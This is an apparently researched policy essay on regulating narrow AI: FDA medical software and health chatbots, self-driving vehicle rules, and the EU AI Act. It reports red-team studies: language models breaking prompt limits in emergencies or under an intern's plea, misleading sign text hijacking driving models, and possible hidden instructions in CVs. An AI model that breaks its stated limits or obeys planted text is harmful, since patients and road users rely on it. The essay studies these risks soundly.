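*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found that 47% did not describe the design of the study behind the device. Companies had recalled 40 of these devices, 113 times in all. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 devices in a larger, overlapping sample of 950. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation.

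About 6% of devices in each sample had a recall, but this figure is hard to interpret. Many recalls only correct a fault and don't take the product off the market. But a recall also requires someone to notice the fault, and a doctor who relies on software to find abnormal images may never learn about the ones it missed.

The case for a separate regulatory track for narrow AI depends largely on evaluators being able to test narrow systems properly. It seems they can, but the 510(k) route seldom requires anyone to measure whether patients benefit. A legislator who copied it for other narrow AI would get a workable approval process but fairly weak evidence of benefit.

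### Chatbots sold without a medical purpose

Intended use works as a boundary when a company has to state a product's purpose to sell it. Software that reads capsule endoscopy images has to be sold for that purpose, because nobody would buy it for anything else. But a general chatbot sells without a medical purpose, so its developer can disclaim medical use and lose almost no sales.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Users can still ask it what is causing a symptom, such as a lingering cough.

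Doctors use chatbots too, and software for health professionals has a separate exemption from the device rules if it supports their judgement and lets them check the basis for each recommendation themselves. In 2022 the FDA published non-binding guidance on how it interpreted the limits of this exemption. Under that guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it advised on an emergency, when nobody has time to check the reasoning.

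In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether general models stay within those limits when told to. They instructed 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a doctor's judgement without replacing it, and to avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. Each model then received a question about preventive care, a request for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke, and finally a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do.

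The researchers wrote scenarios for five medical specialties and ran each one five times, so each model answered each request 25 times. They then repeated the experiment with a longer instruction containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of final answers that contained device-like advice.

| Request | Instruction | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Short or with examples | 0% | 0% |
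| Emergency | Short | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | With examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Short | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | With examples | 68% | 76% |

Both models followed the instruction when the subject was preventive care but often broke it in emergencies. Adding the examples did not change the overall emergency figures. The plea was meant to get past the instruction, but GPT-4 was already breaking the instruction without the plea and did so less often after it.

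Some of the advice, such as giving antibiotics through a vein, was suitable only for trained staff. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3's suggestion of aspirin for an opioid overdose.

The experiment was small, used only a written prompt to constrain the models, and tested two models that are now long out of date. Researchers are developing technical ways to confine a general model to one task, and these might work. Weissman and colleagues classified answers by their content, whereas the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends, so their results don't show that OpenAI or Meta sold an illegal device. The results do suggest that a disclaimer is poor evidence of what a product will do when a patient is in danger.

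General models are also used in medicine under the other exemptions. The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* describes Nuance DAX Copilot, which records a patient's visit and writes the clinical notes inside an electronic records program. If the software leaves out an allergy, the next doctor to read the notes may prescribe the wrong drug, even though writing notes sounds like administrative work.

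### How the FDA changed its rules in 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on decision support and one on wellness products, without first asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time, Martin Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI.

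The FDA will use "enforcement discretion" for certain prediction software used in decision support, meaning it could apply the device rules but chooses not to. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the changes as leaning towards deregulation. The agency still considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or directs it, and whether the professional can review the basis for a recommendation. A claim or function that suggests time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. If a company sold a product for emergencies like those in the Weissman experiment, that use would probably still weigh in favour of FDA oversight.

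The National Law Review reports that the wellness guidance relaxes oversight of some products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen levels, provided they meet certain criteria. Makers must limit their claims to general wellness rather than specific diseases. Two wristbands with the same sensor could therefore be regulated differently if one company promised to help users keep fit and the other to detect high blood pressure. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the two documents are not wholesale revisions. That seems fair, since they move the boundary of regulation but still base it mainly on intended use.

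Generative AI is a separate problem for the FDA, which had not authorised any device that uses it by September 2026. The agency had granted several "breakthrough" designations, which help companies get through review faster but don't permit them to sell the device. In November, Harrison.ai announced that it had received one for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

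Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market stay just outside the regulated area because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". A company can offer a tool that answers patients' questions today if it disclaims a medical purpose, but it has to gather evidence and wait if it states one. The rules may therefore be excluding the products whose makers are most willing to have them tested.

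Mental health shows the same split. Limbic, a company whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use before authorisation. Commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's purview, though people use them for mental health too. At a meeting of FDA advisers in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health, and said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices, but when MedTech Dive asked whether it was working on a policy for generative AI in mental health, the health department gave no explicit answer.

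### The August discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. It has no legal force, and the FDA states on its web page that the paper proposes no change in policy. It is still the best guide to how the FDA might regulate medical products built on general models.

The FDA suggests rating the risk of each function on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale runs from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. A risk score for future heart disease would rank low on this scale, and software that tells a patient to go to hospital now would rank higher. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for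 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights a difficulty that the FDA itself raises. A conversation may start with general information and become more directive, so a single chat can move up the first scale while the declared purpose stays the same.

Nobody can test every question that a patient might type, so the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Software would first take benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. A clinical stage would follow. In one version of this stage, called shadow deployment, the software runs in a working hospital but nobody acts on its output, and reviewers compare its answers with what the doctors did. The company would evaluate the finished product, not the general model underneath it, though the model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model.

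The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could help with products that change often, but it would expose patients to problems that a stricter review might have caught. Follow-up on existing devices has been weak even for software with one task, which is a reason for caution. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

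Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices. A better test for devices wouldn't apply to a chatbot that isn't classified as a device. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### What to do about general chatbots

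Regulators could require general models to decline requests for diagnosis or treatment. This wouldn't need a new approval process, and a regulator could check compliance by sending test questions. The Weissman experiment suggests that giving the model a written instruction to decline is not enough. In a few cases Llama-3 started to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal, so a filter may work better. But those refusals were in response to questions about preventive care, and about half of its answers in emergencies still gave device-like advice.

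Even a perfect filter would block some advice that could save a life. In the overdose scenario, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Bystanders can do all three. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has no category for AI that advises a bystander. A rule could allow standard first aid and block the rest, but someone would have to list what is allowed and keep the list current.

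Another option is to hold whoever deploys the model liable for harm. This is reasonable for a hospital, which can vet a tool before its doctors use it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups instead want the FDA to make technology companies responsible, because the groups consider those companies best placed to evaluate their products. The groups have a point where a developer can change the model without the hospital knowing. With a consumer chatbot, there is no hospital in between, so the developer is also the deployer. A patient who sues would have to show that the chatbot's answer caused the harm, which is difficult if she might have delayed seeing a doctor anyway.

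The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues for regulating chatbots by what they actually do. It argues that the FDA already has this power because the agency may infer intended use from how a company designs and distributes a product and from what the company knows about its customers. By this argument, if ChatGPT Health lacks safeguards against people using it for diagnosis, diagnosis is part of its intended use, whatever the company stated in its announcement.

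This is persuasive for a product with "Health" in its name that accepts medical records, but less so for an ordinary chatbot that also gets requests for recipes and code. If knowing that users ask such questions were enough, nearly every general model would be a medical device. Industry would resist that, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) already insists that tools outside the legal definition should stay outside the framework.

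The best version of the function test would probably start with products that companies design or promote for health, and treat a disclaimer as only one piece of evidence. The FDA would then have to authorise chatbots that can discuss any disease, although its reviews normally cover a specific use. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new route for "generalized" decision support, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess such broad systems for safety, effectiveness and fairness.

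## Self-driving vehicles: rules tied to stated operating conditions

A self-driving vehicle has one task, but how well it drives depends on where and when. A robotaxi that copes with wide, dry streets in Phoenix may fail in snow. Its maker therefore declares an operational design domain, which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself. The maker chooses this domain, much as the maker of a medical device chooses its intended use. But while a doctor can use a device off-label, a self-driving vehicle has to detect when it reaches the limits of its domain and stop driving itself.

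### A robotaxi in fog

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the operating conditions it has approved for each company. Under its November 2026 list, Nuro may deploy vehicles in two counties south of San Francisco at any hour, at 25 to 35 mph, on dry or wet pavement, in light rain, and in light to moderate fog but not heavy fog (California DMV, 2026).

Suppose a robotaxi with these limits is doing 30 mph when the fog thickens. California DMV's 2026 rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the maker to have already certified that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside its domain. The maker must also have described how the vehicle identifies dangerous weather and how it responds, such as by pulling out of the traffic lanes or continuing to a place where it can stop safely.

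The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is more specific about the steps. The vehicle must recognise fog, rain, snow, light levels, lane markings and the type of road, and it must anticipate leaving its stated operating conditions. When it reaches the limit of those conditions, it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a halt in the safest possible place and warning any remote operator. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate from 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) takes about 3.4 seconds and 22 metres, so the vehicle has to react while it can still detect obstacles well beyond that distance. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the problem has gone.

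Some systems can hand control over to a person in the driver's seat. Mercedes-Benz has approval for such a system on certain California highways in daytime at up to 40 mph, but not in heavy fog.

An inspector can test all this by putting a vehicle in artificial fog, or simulating it, and checking whether the vehicle stops. The weak point is that California's list doesn't define where "moderate" fog ends, so the maker has to set a measurable limit and somebody has to check that the limit is sensible.

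Stopping can also cause trouble. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. California now requires companies to report such stoppages.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The forum voted twice on the same requirements because countries belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

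The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) stated that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules require five things of a manufacturer:

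- It must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from design to retirement, and auditors must examine that system.
- It must test on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on.
- It must write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its domain.
- It must monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.
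- It must fit a recorder that stores safety data.

The draft requires the vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. It sets no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's reading in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This seems reasonable, since no list of tests could cover every street. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of the officials who read the safety case, and two countries could reach different answers on the same evidence.

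In countries that approve vehicles before sale, this is approval before release. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles has also limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year since 2022, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The Commission is lifting that limit first for systems that park a car by themselves at low speed.

### State permits and federal recalls

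American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard specifically covers automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, even though the country voted for it.

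States decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads, and California has the most detailed rules. Companies there must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they can apply to deploy. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles for each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies must also submit a safety case.

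The mileage is too low to show that a system is safe, though it can reveal a bad one. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, explains why. At the time, the US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is roughly e raised to the power of −(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*), which falls to 5% only at about 275 million miles. California's two phases add up to 100,000 miles, less than a two-thousandth of that, so the state relies on the safety case and on what happens after deployment.

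These rules slow companies down. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that certain changes, such as new hours or a new area, require an amended permit and more test miles. If the vehicles are safer than human drivers, delaying them also means more deaths on American roads, where about 40,000 people die each year.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

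Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its first California deployment permit in 2021. The permit limited Cruise to parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph (California DMV, 2021). Cruise later expanded its service.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

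Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had intended officials to learn what happened by watching the video and did not point out the dragging. It also found that staff had connection problems in some of their meetings with officials.

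On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, effective immediately. It said that the vehicles were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a crash. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

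The operational design domain did not prevent this, because a person can end up under a car on any approved street. The state was able to act through the company's permit, which it took away in three weeks. It could have done so sooner if it had not depended on the company for the video. The 2026 rules still allow immediate suspension for misrepresentation, and they add milder measures, such as shrinking the fleet or banning driving in certain weather.

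### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running, and Waymo declined.

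In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. This kind of recall doesn't take vehicles off the road, and Waymo had already installed the new software before filing. The district reported more violations in the following weeks, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

California's 2026 rules let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles that have an open federal recall on their driving system. That power may have little effect if a company can install a fix before it files the recall, because the recall may then close even if no one has shown that the fix works.

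### How safe the vehicles are

The best evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that its vehicles drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. They compared the crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo drives and for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles through September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

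Waymo employees wrote the study, although the company publishes its crash data so that others can check it. The mileage is too small to show much about deaths, because human drivers would have had less than one death in 56.7 million miles at the national rate. The figures also cover only one company in good operating conditions, so they provide little evidence about its competitors or about driving in snow.

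The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while the standard in the UN rules is a competent driver. An earlier Waymo study simulated real fatal crashes in Arizona. When Waymo's software drove the vehicle responding to someone else's mistake, it avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of an attentive, sober human avoided 62.5%. This is a much smaller advantage than Waymo had over the comparison group.

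### Why this boundary holds

A company needs a permit to deploy robotaxis on public roads in California, and officials can withdraw it. Robotaxis are large and carry number plates, and a company that loses its permit can't copy them elsewhere to keep operating, as it might with software. Their failures are also more visible than those of medical software, which may miss a tumour without anyone noticing. Passers-by film robotaxi failures, school buses carry cameras, and police now issue notices to the manufacturer when a vehicle commits a moving violation.

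Companies can still avoid the stricter rules by keeping a human nominally in charge, because the UN regulation does not cover assisted systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers through city streets, but the owner must watch the road and take over when needed, so the law treats the owner as the driver. In autumn 2026, the Tesla subsidiary that runs its robotaxi business had a California permit only for testing with a safety driver. The "Supervised" label on the consumer product works rather like a chatbot's medical disclaimer, except that a crash soon shows whether people were really supervising.

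### When the driver is a general model

Developers have begun to build driving software on vision-and-language models, which learn from images and text together and can describe a scene or read a sign. In 2024 Waymo published research on EMMA, a driving model based on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images and produces a planned path as text. In December 2025 the company said its main driving system includes a component trained from Gemini, meant to help with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Because a general model can already recognize a fire, the company doesn't have to collect thousands of examples from the road.

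The vehicle remains a narrow product, because all it can do with this knowledge is steer, brake and signal. Relins and Birks would still treat it as general-purpose, because they judge the underlying model, not the product built around it. That seems excessive for weapons risks, at least while the model can't be used outside the car, but they have a point about reliability. *CHAI*, a study of attacks on robots and vehicles that use such models, tested the effect of putting signs with misleading text in front of the cameras. In the driving tests, about four in five attacks changed the model's decision. These were experimental systems, not commercial robotaxis, but older driving software that only recognises standard road signs could not fail in this way.

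Current rules may not alert officials when a company replaces a purpose-built driving model with a general one. California lists seven changes that require an amended permit, including a new road type and a speed increase of more than 15 mph. New driving software is not on the list, so a company could switch models and keep its permit if the operating conditions stayed the same. The EU's written rules are stricter. They define a vehicle type partly by the design of its driving system and require an identification number for the approved software, so the approval authority would probably need to review such a switch.

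Safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN rules "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The rules apply whatever model a vehicle uses, but a safety case is harder to write for an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images directly into driving decisions. With separate modules, an engineer can test whether the software detected a pedestrian before testing whether it braked. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN expert group has end-to-end systems on its agenda for its meeting of 7–11 December 2026, and final drafts of the next amendments are not due until January 2029.

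Whether a ban on general AI would cover these vehicles depends on what it prohibits. Under Aguirre's plan, driving software built from scratch would probably be strong in autonomy and intelligence but not generality. That would put it in tier 2, where a company needs an approved safety case and independent audits, much as under the UN rules. If the software were derived from a general model, that model's training compute would count toward the software's total. If the original model exceeded the compute cap, the plan would have barred the company from training it.

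A ban only on future training would be milder, because carmakers could keep adapting existing general models and would lose only the improvements from later ones. Waymo built most of the safety record in the Kusano study before it published any work on driving with Gemini, which suggests that safe driving on familiar streets doesn't need the most powerful general models. Those models may matter more for rare events and new cities.

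Legislators could also exempt narrow products, but they would have to decide whether the exemption covers the general model a product came from. If it does, a company could train a banned model and call it a component of a car. If it doesn't, a carmaker using such a model would have to find another base model or build its own.

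## The EU AI Act: separate duties for uses and for general-purpose models

A law that exempts narrow products must also settle how to treat the general models they may run on. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sells a system for a sensitive use has one set of duties, and the company that developed the general-purpose model inside it has another. The Act is the main law that regulates both, but its rules for general-purpose models are far milder than those Aguirre proposes. They don't cap how much compute developers may use, require a licence before training, or ban any class of general model.

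The Act's bans apply to particular practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both small purpose-built apps and large general models can break these rules.

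### High-risk uses

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems. Most of these are high-risk because their makers intend them for a use listed in the Act. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. Cars, however, stay mostly under the vehicle rules.

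A mammogram reader would therefore be high-risk in Europe, and a crude reoffending score like COMPAS probably would be too, though it would have no requirements under Aguirre's plan. The classification doesn't depend on how capable such a system is. The Act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts job applications into a standard format, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

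The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, has to:

- identify the system's risks, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use;
- check that its training and test data are relevant and representative, and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the system so that a person can understand its output and overrule it;
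- achieve a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions.

Before selling the system, the provider must have it assessed against these requirements. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. For some biometric systems and most regulated products, an outside body must do it. The organisation that uses the system also has duties, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it.

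These requirements suit a narrow system because its provider can measure its accuracy and knows which data went into it. They are stricter in one respect than the duties for general models, because a general model needs no such assessment before it goes on sale.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models are mostly about information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act requires a developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

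Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need to appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that limits use to research or requires large users to pay doesn't qualify.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties and cannot use the open-source exemption. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

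| Who has duties | What triggers them | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Intended use, or role in a regulated product | Risk management, data checks, human oversight, assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Developer of a general model | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
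| Developer of a general model with systemic risk | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The general duties, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 |

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists, as an application would under Aguirre's licensing system. But the company can start training without waiting for a reply.

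### Where the Commission draws the line

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks, however the developer sells it. This definition includes no numerical threshold. The Commission considered it impractical to list all the abilities that make a model general, so under its guidelines a model probably counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

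The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data, so such a model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments. The April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10²², according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models it had used as examples came from academics and non-profits doing research.

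The output requirement excludes some very large models. The guidelines give the examples of a model trained only to play chess or video games and one trained only to model the weather. Each was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the compute threshold, but neither meets the test because neither generates language or makes pictures from text. AlphaFold 3 would probably also be excluded because it outputs molecular structures, though experts dispute its status.

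Other models meet the test but are still narrow. The Commission would not count a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose if transcribing is all it does competently, even though it generates text and is well over the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, the same is true of models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged parts of images or compose songs. Conversely, a model below 10²³ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

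These exceptions make the test fairer, but they again require developers to judge whether a model can perform a "wide range" of tasks, which the numerical threshold was meant to avoid. The guidelines don't specify how many tasks that takes. A model that only transcribes speech is easy to classify, but the developer of one that transcribes, translates and summarises meetings and drafts the follow-up emails would have to make a judgement that the Commission might not share.

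Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but must meet the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

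South Korea's threshold is higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Schwab and colleagues report that a model must also meet two other conditions, which concern whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have systemic risk under EU law but fall outside the Korean category.

The EU's criterion is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the threshold to rise as models improve. This keeps the class small but works badly for some dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The Commission could address this by designating such a model, if it noticed the problem.

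When a company distils a large model into a small one, the guidelines, unlike Aguirre's rules, let it leave out the compute used to train the large model. It must count the compute used to generate the outputs that the small model learned from, unless those outputs are publicly available. A distilled model could therefore do much of what the large model does while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP. This is one of several ways in which compute thresholds become less effective over time.

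### A company that fine-tunes a model for hiring

Suppose a software company wants to sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. It downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters, which another company trained on 15 trillion word fragments. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model is general-purpose but below the threshold for systemic risk. The software company fine-tunes it on 200,000 past applications of about 2,000 fragments each.

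Under another of the Commission's compute tests, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A third of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.1 × 10²⁴, and the company's fine-tuning used only about 1.7 × 10²⁰. It would have to train on about 2.5 billion applications to reach the limit. If the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would instead be a third of the relevant threshold, which here is a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the fine-tuning would still be far below it.

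The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. A company whose modification did reach it would only have to document its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model would be presumed to have systemic risk too, and the company would take on the full set of extra duties.

The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork about models they didn't build. Its weakness is the assumption that a model's risks change in proportion to the compute used to modify it. Wang and colleagues note that the effects of fine-tuning vary and are hard to predict, and one of the papers they cite found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave across many others. The content of the new data may matter more for safety than the amount of compute.

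The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. From December 2027 it will have to check its data for bias, test the tool's accuracy, write instructions and let recruiters overrule the ranking. An employer that uses the tool will have to tell applicants about it.

The company may struggle to do some of this. Past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who would have done the job well, so it is unclear what an accurate ranking is, whether the tool is narrow or general. With the general model, the company also doesn't know everything in the original training data, and an applicant might hide instructions to the model in a CV. Relins and Birks would judge the whole tool as general-purpose AI because of these added problems. The Act requires the original developer to help by documenting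 the model, but the developer may be exempt because this model is open-source. The company would then have to rely on what the developer has published, which must at least include the model's capabilities and limitations.

A recruiter could also paste the applications into a general chatbot instead of using a specialised tool. Someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act and take on all of a provider's duties. Few recruiters are likely to know this, and an inspector would have trouble detecting this use. In medicine, a chatbot's developer can avoid the device rules by disclaiming medical use. If a developer disclaims high-risk uses under the AI Act, the duties can move to the user, who is the party least able to test the model.

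### Why the narrow track came second

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The delay is 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act. The postponed duties cover uses in areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

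In the hiring example, Europe therefore already has enforceable rules for the general model, but the Act's rules for the hiring tool itself will not apply until the end of 2027. Companies must still follow discrimination and data-protection law in the meantime. High-risk systems already on sale when the new duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so a company that launches its tool in 2027 may avoid those duties for longer.

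This order is surprising if narrow AI is the easier kind to regulate. Each narrow system is easier to test, but there are many of them, in fields as different as policing and banking. The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards telling companies how to comply weren't ready. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026. National authorities were late too, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

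The duties for general-purpose models needed much less preparation than the duties for uses. They mainly require documents and risk assessments, they apply to a few dozen companies, and one office enforces them. A government that wants guardrails for narrow AI should probably expect those guardrails to take most of the administrative work, even if most of the political argument is about general models.

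### Enforcement so far

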